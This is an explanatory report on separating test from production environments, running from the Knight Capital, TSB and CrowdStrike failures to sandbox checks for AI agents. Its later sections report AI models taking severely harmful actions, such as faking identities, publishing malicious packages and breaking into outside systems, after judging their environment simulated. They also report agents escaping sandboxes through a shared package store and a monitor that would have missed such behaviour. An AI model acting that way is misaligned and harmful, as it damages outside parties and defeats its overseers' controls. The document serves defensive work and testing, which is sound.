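Knight used eight servers to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. It had written new code for these servers to replace an old function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. The new code reused a marker on orders, called a flag, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work.

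Seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth ran a function called Power Peg, which had originally counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight had moved the counting to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, so the eighth server kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders and roughly 4 million trades.

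Testing the new code more thoroughly would not have prevented this, because the new code worked. The failure occurred because Knight had not installed that code on the eighth server, though it thought it had. According to the SEC, a simple check of the installation could have found the missed server, and a retest in 2005 could have found the broken count.

The SEC found that Power Peg was part of Knight's order router, a function that Knight had once used and then discontinued. This doesn't support the popular account that Power Peg was a test program that got into production by accident. Soon after the failure, the market data company Nanex wrote that it believed Knight had "accidentally released the test software", as the International Business Times reported.

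Knight did lose money because of test data on another occasion, when an error in October 2011 led to a loss of nearly $7.5 million. It had used the data in a weekend disaster recovery exercise, and one trading desk was still using it to generate price quotes when the market opened on Monday. The SEC criticised Knight for responding narrowly, with changes meant to stop that exact problem from happening again.

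### TSB's second data centre

At the British bank TSB, protecting live services reduced what a test could show. In April 2018 TSB, which had about 5.2 million customers, moved from its former owner's computers to a new platform built by SABIS, a technology company in TSB's banking group. The platform ran on two data centres at the same time so that customers could still use key services if one failed.

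TSB had planned to test both centres together in the production environment, to see how the platform coped with many users. In the weeks before the move, it accepted SABIS's proposal to test only one. The *Final Notice* (2022) from the PRA, which regulates the safety of British banks, calls the resulting test environment "distinctly different" from production.

Some services were already running on the new platform. Tech Monitor reported that the law firm Slaughter and May, which investigated for TSB's board, found that one data centre was "reserved for live purposes". The bank had no dedicated environment for performance tests, so it could not test both centres without some risk to live customers. The FCA, which regulates how financial firms treat customers, found in its *Final Notice* (2022) that TSB considered only that risk and not the risk of skipping the test. A second pair of data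 centres would have let TSB test without putting live customers at risk, but would probably have been very expensive.

After the move, configuration errors involving the two centres interrupted internet and mobile banking. The FCA thinks the dropped test would probably have found a problem that caused this. The PRA says only that TSB lost an opportunity to find some of the errors. The test would not have prevented every failure, since telephone banking and branch systems failed too. TSB received 225,492 complaints about the move over the following year.

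TSB also lowered the load target for internet banking after the system failed to meet it in tests, according to Tech Monitor.

The people who approved the move may not have known about the missing test. TSB's technology staff decided informally to leave it out and did not record the decision. The final test report mentioned the omission for digital services, but the memo summarising the tests did not state it explicitly. BBC News' *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report* quotes Paul Pester, the chief executive at the time, as saying that the decision was kept from him and the board, and that they would never have gone ahead had they known about the shortcuts. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but a summary that reports only passed tests does make it easier to approve a move without knowing that a test was left out.

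### CrowdStrike's twenty-first field

On July 19, 2024, a CrowdStrike update sent more than 8 million Windows computers into a loop of crashes and restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The company's security software runs partly inside the Windows kernel, so a fault there can crash the whole computer.

The update contained patterns for recognising attacks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that each pattern could refer to 21 pieces of information about activity on the computer, but the installed software supplied only 20. The tests did not reveal the mismatch because they used a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the software never had to read the missing one. The July update included a pattern that required a particular value there, so the software tried to read past the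 end of its list, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike also had a validator, a program that checked each update before release. It compared the update with a written definition that listed 21 fields, so its check relied on the same mistaken assumption that the software would supply all of them. In its preliminary report, CrowdStrike lists trust in this validator and the success of earlier updates among its reasons for releasing the new one. Four updates of the same kind had worked in production since March, but none had used the 21st field, so their success was not evidence that an update using it would work.

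The condition missing from the test involved data, but CrowdStrike could have reproduced it without real customer data. It would have needed only one test computer and one pattern with a specific value in the last field. CrowdStrike now has automated tests that put specific values in every field.

### How much simple tests can find

Many other severe failures would also have been easy to reproduce. Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, studied 198 failures that users reported in five widely used systems for storing and processing data across many machines. Almost all could be reproduced with three machines or fewer, although companies often run these systems on hundreds. A unit test, which checks one small piece of a program by itself, could reproduce 77% of the failures.

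The researchers looked most closely at 48 catastrophic failures, which affected all or most users. In 92% of these, the program had detected an error that need not have been serious and then handled it badly. For 58% of the failures, simple tests of the error-handling code could have found the fault. In some cases, a programmer had left that code empty or written only a note to finish it later.

This evidence weakens the claim that only production could have revealed a fault. Engineers can switch off a disk or return an error on purpose in a small, isolated environment, which few companies would want to do while customers are using the system. But Yuan and colleagues worked backwards from known failures. Reproducing a failure is much easier than choosing, before it happens, which of thousands of possible tests to write, and many of these failures needed several events in a particular order.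 Some faults, as at TSB, also depend on how large parts of a system work together, which a unit test can't cover.

### The rule of three

A test that finds no failures still leaves room for some. Suppose each run of a program fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

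(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

This shortcut is called the rule of three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%, so 10,000 similar runs in production could still contain about 30 failures, though there may be none. A team that can't tolerate 30 wrong refunds has not yet tested enough.

The rule assumes that the runs are independent. If the shop's 1,000 runs consist of ten complaints repeated 100 times each, and the complaint largely decides whether the agent fails, the shop has closer to ten observations than 1,000, and the upper bound rises to about 26%. The rule also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If the shop's checks detect only half of them, the bound doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%.

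It also assumes that production runs have the same chance of failure as test runs, which is not true when the environment changes. Suppose the shop tests its agent 1,000 times against a fake payment service that always replies at once, and the agent never sends a refund twice. In production, the service is slow for 2% of refunds, and the agent repeats half of those because it treats the delay as a failure. Out of 10,000 refunds, 200 will be slow and 100 will be sent twice, more than three times the supposed limit of 30. More test runs would not reveal the problem, because the fake service never replies slowly.

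If the shop knows how often an untested condition occurs, it can allow for it. Let q be the share of production runs that meet the condition. In the worst case all of them fail, so the bound becomes

q + (1 − q) × 3/n

With q at 2% and n at 1,000, this is about 2.3%, or 230 failures in 10,000 runs. Almost all of that comes from the untested 2%, so testing slow replies would help far more than repeating the existing test. But q is unknown for a condition nobody has thought of. Before July 2024, CrowdStrike had no reason to estimate how often an update would use the 21st field.

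AI agents can have the same problem because of how they are trained. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that agents trained only on recorded data may behave unpredictably if live conditions differ even slightly from the recorded ones.

### AI models that recognise a test

Unlike an ordinary program, an AI model can sometimes tell whether a customer is invented. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, which means that, given one test and one real example, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. Both the model and people did better on agents' work than on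 ordinary chats.

These models are now more than a year old, and the researchers asked them the question directly. A model that can answer when asked may not raise the question unprompted or act on the answer. Anthropic's 2026 replication of its own incidents comes closer to measuring whether models act on the answer.

Anthropic built a simulated version of the hacking exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Another AI system, the auditor, ran the simulation and wrote the messages from the people in it. Anthropic then counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. Across 150 runs, the rate was 82% for Mythos 5, 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

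In all the harmful runs that Anthropic reviewed, the model believed the situation was fake in some way. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, the model treated the whole environment as simulated in its written reasoning. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people or companies were bots or actors. The two newer models did severe harm only after stating that the environment was simulated.

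In the replication, unlike in the original incidents, the models were right that they were in a test, so Anthropic doubts how far the results apply to the real world. A model may have reasonably concluded this after noticing that messages supposedly from people read as if an AI had written them. The auditor was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates above those of a fixed test. And Anthropic doesn't know how often deployed models meet the conditions that produced the harm, such as an impossible task. The 82% is therefore not an estimate of how Mythos 5 would behave in deployment.

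It is also hard to know whether a model's awareness of being tested makes its results look better or worse. Anthropic notes that a model that recognises a test might behave better in order to pass it, or worse because it thinks no real person will be harmed. The true failure rate could therefore be higher or lower than the measured one, so a team doesn't know in which direction to add a margin for error.

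Comparing models in the same test avoids part of this problem, and Mythos 5 did much worse than the other two. But rankings can also depend on the test. Anthropic also restarted the recorded incidents with other models. Opus 5 declined to continue every time in the record of the malicious package, but almost never in the record of the internal research model. These replays contain evidence from real systems, which the simulation lacks, but each covered a single step and put the model in the middle of another model's work.

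Separation during training may contribute to the problem. AI companies train models largely in simulated environments, and Anthropic suspects that its models may have learned to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training runs, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the website or program it was using was simulated, which was true. The same assumption is dangerous in production, where the websites and programs are real. More convincing simulations would make test results easier to trust, but they may also give a model less reason to believe that a real website is real.

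### Releasing a change in stages

A staged release, which widens only if nothing goes wrong in the first stage, complements separate testing because the first stage uses real servers, customers and data. An AI agent running in that stage will also be correct if it concludes that it is in production. But any failure affects real people, so a team should first remove the faults it can find in a separate environment.

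CrowdStrike had not released these updates in stages. It now releases them to successively larger groups of computers, waiting after each one to collect data. If the July update had gone first to 1% of the computers that crashed, and the company had stopped there, about 80,000 would have failed instead of more than 8 million. The disadvantage is that computers in later groups wait longer for protection against new attacks, which these updates are meant to provide quickly.

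A bank can also move to a new system in stages. IBM, which TSB hired after the failure, described a comparable project in which the bank ran and reversed several trial migrations before the launch. The system then opened first to project members, then to staff, selected customers and finally everyone, according to Computer Weekly.

The early stages of a rollout provide evidence about a change only if they use it. Knight installed its new code over several days, on a few servers at a time, but the trading programme that needed the code began only on August 1. The earlier days therefore apparently showed little about how the servers would handle the new orders. TSB had put some services on its new platform before the main move, but they were simpler and relied on a less complex chain of suppliers. The FCA notes that an audit of those services did not clearly identify this limitation.

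Someone also has to watch for signs of trouble and be able to stop the rollout. Before the market opened on August 1, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Nobody acted on them, partly because Knight had not designed these messages as alerts. A small first stage can also miss capacity problems, since 1% of a bank's customers may not put enough load on the system to show that it can't handle the rest.

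### Actions that nobody can undo

Staged release limits how many people a fault affects, but it doesn't repair the harm to those in the first stage. A team can usually undo a change such as a new button on a website, but TSB could not go back to its old platform once it had moved its customers' data. It had to fix the new platform while customers were using it, and took until December 2018 to return to normal.

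Restoring old software can also do harm. During the 45 minutes, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The old Power Peg code then handled the flagged orders on those servers, and they began to send unwanted orders too. Removing the new code also did not undo the trades that Knight had already made.

A single run of an AI agent can do irreversible damage, however few runs the first stage allows. The malicious package that Mythos 5 published had already run on outside machines when Anthropic discovered the incident. In such cases, limiting what each action can do helps more than limiting the number of runs. The shop could cap the agent's refunds at $20 and hold each one for a day so staff can cancel mistakes. It can't delay every action, though. If customers expect an immediate answer, the agent's messages have to go out at once, and one could disclose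 another customer's address before staff can stop it.

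## Checking that the separation holds

Some of an agent's actions can't be undone, so its team needs to know before a run starts that the boundary around it works. A network diagram or a supplier's description of its sandbox shows only what somebody meant to build. Until somebody tries to cross the boundary and fails, the team is only assuming that it exists. Anthropic and Irregular wrongly assumed that their hacking exercises were cut off from the internet, and one request to a public website from inside the environment would have exposed the mistake. Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that it had relied largely on the environment's configuration and had also needed a process for verifying that a sandbox was sealed.

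The same request would not have revealed the gap at OpenAI, where the network blocked direct connections but agents got out through a package store. A useful check therefore covers the internet connection and every service and credential available in the test.

### A procedure for each run

1. List every service that the test can contact, every service that those can contact in turn, and every credential that a program in the test could read.
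2. From inside the environment, attempt harmless connections and requests that should fail.
3. If any of them succeeds, don't start the run, or stop it if it has started.
4. Repeat the attempts after every change to the settings, tools, credentials or shared services.
5. During the run, watch for any use of decoy credentials.
6. Afterwards, reset the stored state, revoke the run's credentials and confirm that they no longer work.

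The attempts have to go through each tool the agent will have, including any, such as web search, that run outside the sandbox.

A failed attempt can also be misleading. If a connection from staging to the live database times out, the network may have blocked it, or the database may have been restarting. Sending the same request from both staging and a production machine at the same moment shows which happened, because if the network is blocking staging, the request should fail there and succeed in production.

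One working boundary can hide the absence of another. If the network blocks staging from reaching the live database, the database never receives the staging password, so the tester can't tell whether the password would have worked. To find out, someone has to try it from a machine that can reach the database. Otherwise, a team whose staging password also works in production will record both the network block and the password separation as working.

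The attempts must be harmless in case they succeed. Logging in and disconnecting is usually enough to test a password. To test whether a program can change live data, the team can add a record to production that belongs to no customer and try to change it.

### The duplicate-records task

Before the shop's agent removes duplicate customers from staging, the shop could make these checks:

| Check | Result if the separation holds | What another result reveals |
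|---|---|---|
| Search the files that the agent can read for credentials | Only staging credentials | A production password left in an old settings file |
| Through the agent's own database client, look for an invented customer who exists only in production | No such customer | The client connects to the live server by default |
| Try the staging password on the live database from a machine with a route to it | The database rejects the login | One identity is valid in both environments |
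| From staging, ask the live order service about an invented order | No connection, or a rejection of the caller | The service accepts any request from inside the company network |
| Plant an invented customer in production and look for the same name in staging after the next copy | The name is missing or masked | Staging receives real customer records |
| Delete an invented customer from staging who also exists in production, then look in production the next day | The live record is still there | The synchronisation job carries deletions into the live table |

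If the order service replies "no such order", it has accepted the caller and looked up the order, so it would probably have cancelled a real one. This reply can be mistaken for a refusal.

The last check takes a night because the synchronisation job runs at night. The shop can't repeat it before every run, but can do so on a schedule and after each change to the job. The other checks, except the one that waits for a new copy, could run automatically in a few minutes.

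None of these checks would find the agent's faulty rule, but the customers it wrongly deleted would be invented ones.

### Decoys, shutdown and cleaning up

A decoy credential looks like a working key but gives access to nothing. No legitimate program uses it, so any attempt to use it is a reason to stop the run. If the shop leaves one in a staging settings file, an agent that hits a login error and searches for another password may try the decoy. The resulting alert can reveal the search before the agent finds a real key. But an agent may find a real key first, or never look, so a run without an alert doesn't show that staging is free of production keys.

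Stopping the agent's program may not be enough. Participants at a NIST workshop warned that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can use several tools and connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The shop would also have to revoke the agent's credentials and cancel jobs it had already started elsewhere, such as a queued batch of deletions.

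Monitoring can limit the damage when a boundary fails, but only if it works faster than the harm. A person alerted within a minute is too late to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds. Monitors can also misclassify what they review. In September, Anthropic tested new monitors on the records of its incidents. Those that act during a run detected the behaviour reliably, but one that reviews the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the malicious package, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated.

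After the run, the shop restores staging to its starting state, including the agent's memory and shared storage. AWS recommends separate memory for test agents, since hostile text from a security test could otherwise remain in a production agent's memory and affect real users. It also recommends reading the logs after each assessment to confirm that the agent used only permitted systems. Finally, the shop tries the revoked credentials again, in case a service has stored an old approval and still accepts them.

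### What the main standards require

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and outside bodies can certify that companies meet it. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison* gives October 31, 2025 as the deadline for moving to the 2022 edition. Control 8.31 of that edition requires companies to separate and secure their development, test and production environments. Control 8.33 requires them to select, protect and manage test information appropriately.

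These controls leave most of the decisions to the company. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 27002, and firms that sell compliance help give more detailed advice. According to ISMS.online, companies should not use sensitive information, including personal data, in development and testing. High Table's *ISO 27001:2022 Annex A 8.33 Test Information* lists measures for data that a company does copy, including access controls that match production, authorisation and a log for each transfer, and deletion immediately after use.

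NIST SP 800-53, the US catalogue of controls, is more specific about what separation has to achieve. One control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CM-4(1) Separate Test Environments*, requires an organisation to analyse changes in a separate test environment before putting them into operation. The separation may be physical or logical, but activity in the test environment must not affect live operations. The catalogue assigns this control to high-impact systems. Another control, quoted in myctrl.tools' *SA-3(2) Use Of Live Or Operational Data*, allows live data in testing if the organisation approves, documents and controls its use and protects the test environment at the same level as the data. The shop could therefore keep real customer records in staging only if it protected staging as well as production. The catalogue also includes least privilege for users and for programs acting on their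 behalf, but an organisation has to decide what each task requires.

The payment card industry's standard, PCI DSS, comes closest to requiring a boundary check. Version 4.0.1, published in 2024, requires access controls that enforce the separation between pre-production and production. It bars live card numbers from pre-production unless that environment has the full protection required for card data, and it requires companies to remove test data and test accounts before a system goes live. If a company uses network segmentation to isolate its card systems, testers must try to get through it at least once a year, or every six months for service providers, and after any change to it. An AI team may change its test environment many times between annual tests, so it has to recognise which changes affect the boundary.

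A company can score well on a measure of separation without having much of it. *16.8*, part of an assessment guide for a widely used set of security controls, counts how many production systems have at least one non-production system. A staging database would count even if its password also opened the production database.

### Federal guidance on AI agents

In October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, CISA and the NSA) set out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The title reflects an executive order of September 2026 that requires federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes the document as the federal government's most detailed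 guidance on securing sandboxes for AI tests.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists practices that include most of the procedure above, such as single-use machines, a strict list of permitted network addresses reached through a monitored gateway, and "canaries", which serve the same purpose as decoy credentials. The agencies advise designing controls on the assumption that AI agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in them. Before restarting after an incident, the organisation should confirm that its monitors, network rules, permission limits and shutdown tools all work. It should also check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. At OpenAI in July, replaying the message board might have shown that the rebuilt package store still let one run leave notes for another.

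The agencies also recommend having both people and AI systems attack the controls before anyone relies on them. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies would have AI systems do this only where an action outside the permitted scope could not harm critical systems.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, an executive of the security company Mitiga objects that the recommended monitoring covers the model, its harness, the host and the network but not identities and access tokens. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, and the recommended practices do call for least privilege and for revoking credentials after an incident. Still, an agent that uses a valid production key over a permitted connection may look normal on the network, and the log of who used the key is then the best evidence.

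NIST addressed identity separately later that month. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes principles that give each agent its own identity and minimal, temporary and revocable access. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all of them.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

Both companies announced remedies in August 2026. The table gives the status that each company reported at the time.

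| Company | Remedy | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Virtual machines for high-risk code, with one layer of network controls at the sandbox and another at the wider cluster | Described as in force, within a new design that OpenAI was still introducing |
| OpenAI | Isolating, restricting or replacing shared services that could offer a way out | Under way |
| OpenAI | Decoys and programs that regularly test the controls | Under way |
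| OpenAI | Alerts to staff at any hour, with authority to end an experiment | In place; coverage of all models connected to tools still a goal |
| OpenAI | A tool to stop evaluations across the company by agent, task or type | In development |
| Anthropic | A program that blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person | Complete for internal hacking evaluations |
| Anthropic | Stronger isolation for high-risk internal hacking evaluations | Complete |
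| Anthropic | A similar blocking program for higher-risk training environments | Mostly in place; some environments still paused |
| Anthropic | Security practices for outside evaluators | In force for the evaluations that had resumed |
| Anthropic | Controls to prevent staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protections | In development |

OpenAI's two network layers address the weakness its agents exploited, as long as the layers don't share a cause of failure, such as one administrator account that can change both. OpenAI says it is adding controls to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits, which would remove one such cause.

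Faster shutdown depends on staff decisions as well as tools. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. But staff got an alert in June and decided the run could continue, which makes OpenAI's new rule more important. It expects staff to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The company was also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

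Anthropic requires organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to verify their sandbox setup before every evaluation. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model's own interface, and the keys for that interface stay outside the sandbox. The organisations must also confirm that each challenge has a solution.

Checking the separation also requires having the model itself look for weaknesses, first by reading the sandbox's configuration and then by trying to escape. During these tests, people watch closely, the sandbox has no internet access, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds it. If 300 independent attempts produce no escape, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1% on the probability of escape per attempt. Some evaluations involve thousands of runs, so even a probability below 1% could result in several escapes.

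Partners must state in every prompt which targets and actions are permitted, and phrase limits as instructions. If someone has left a connection open, "You do not have internet access" is false, as it was in Anthropic's incidents, but "You should not access the internet" still applies. In preliminary experiments at OpenAI, the instructions and harness from its released coding product cut models' tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of its earlier level in some cases. The network still has to block the remaining attempts.

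Outsiders have examined the incidents more than the remedies. OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike to validate its main findings and suggest improvements, while METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour. The remedies went to OpenAI's internal safety group and a committee of its foundation's board. METR's investigation at Anthropic also concerns the incidents. In their August and September reports, neither company mentions outside testing of its new boundaries, so the statuses in the table are the companies' own claims. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complains that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic's later tests of its monitors partly address this complaint, but Anthropic ran them itself.

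### What separation costs

Separation requires a second copy of much of what a company runs. Database branches make it cheap to copy records, but not whole data centres. Test systems also need updates and staff. Otherwise they stop matching production and are forgotten, and attackers can use them to get into the company, as they did with Microsoft's old test tenant.

Work also slows down. Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks after the incidents. In a security effort that began in April, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and paused most new product features. Checks also produce false alarms, and people learn to dismiss warnings. During a month-long freeze that spring, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems ranging from faulty scoring to misconfiguration. In some cases, reviewers had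 wrongly dismissed an automated warning, leaving a flawed environment in use for longer.

A sealed environment is also less realistic. If a test needs a real service, a team can open one connection for one purpose. For example, Anthropic allows evaluations that need the internet, but first works with the partner to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its scope.

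### Exceptions with an owner and an expiry date

Exceptions like this opening tend to stay in place after the reason for them has gone. The developer who needed the connection moves to another project, and nobody else closes it for fear of breaking something. Circumstances can also change while the exception stays the same, as with AISI's decision to allow internet access.

Suppose one of the shop's tests needs live exchange rates. The record of the exception should give the reason, the exact access, the person who approved it, the owner and the expiry date. The access might be a key that can only read exchange rates. The owner is a named person who is responsible for the risk, and if she leaves, the exception ends unless someone else accepts that responsibility.

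The expiry date should take effect automatically. A key that stops working after 14 days ends the access even if the owner is on holiday, whereas a calendar reminder would leave it open. If the shop grants two exceptions a month and never closes them, it will have 72 open after three years. If each expires after 14 days, the shop will usually have one or none open. It is a nuisance when a test stops because its key has expired, but somebody then has to decide whether the access is still necessary.

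Renewing the exception should require a new reason and another look at the risk, or the owner will extend the date out of habit. The boundary check can enforce the exception's scope and expiry date. While the exception lasts, the check passes only if the exchange-rate request succeeds and every other request to production fails. After the expiry date, the exchange-rate request must fail too, and no run starts while the old key still works.
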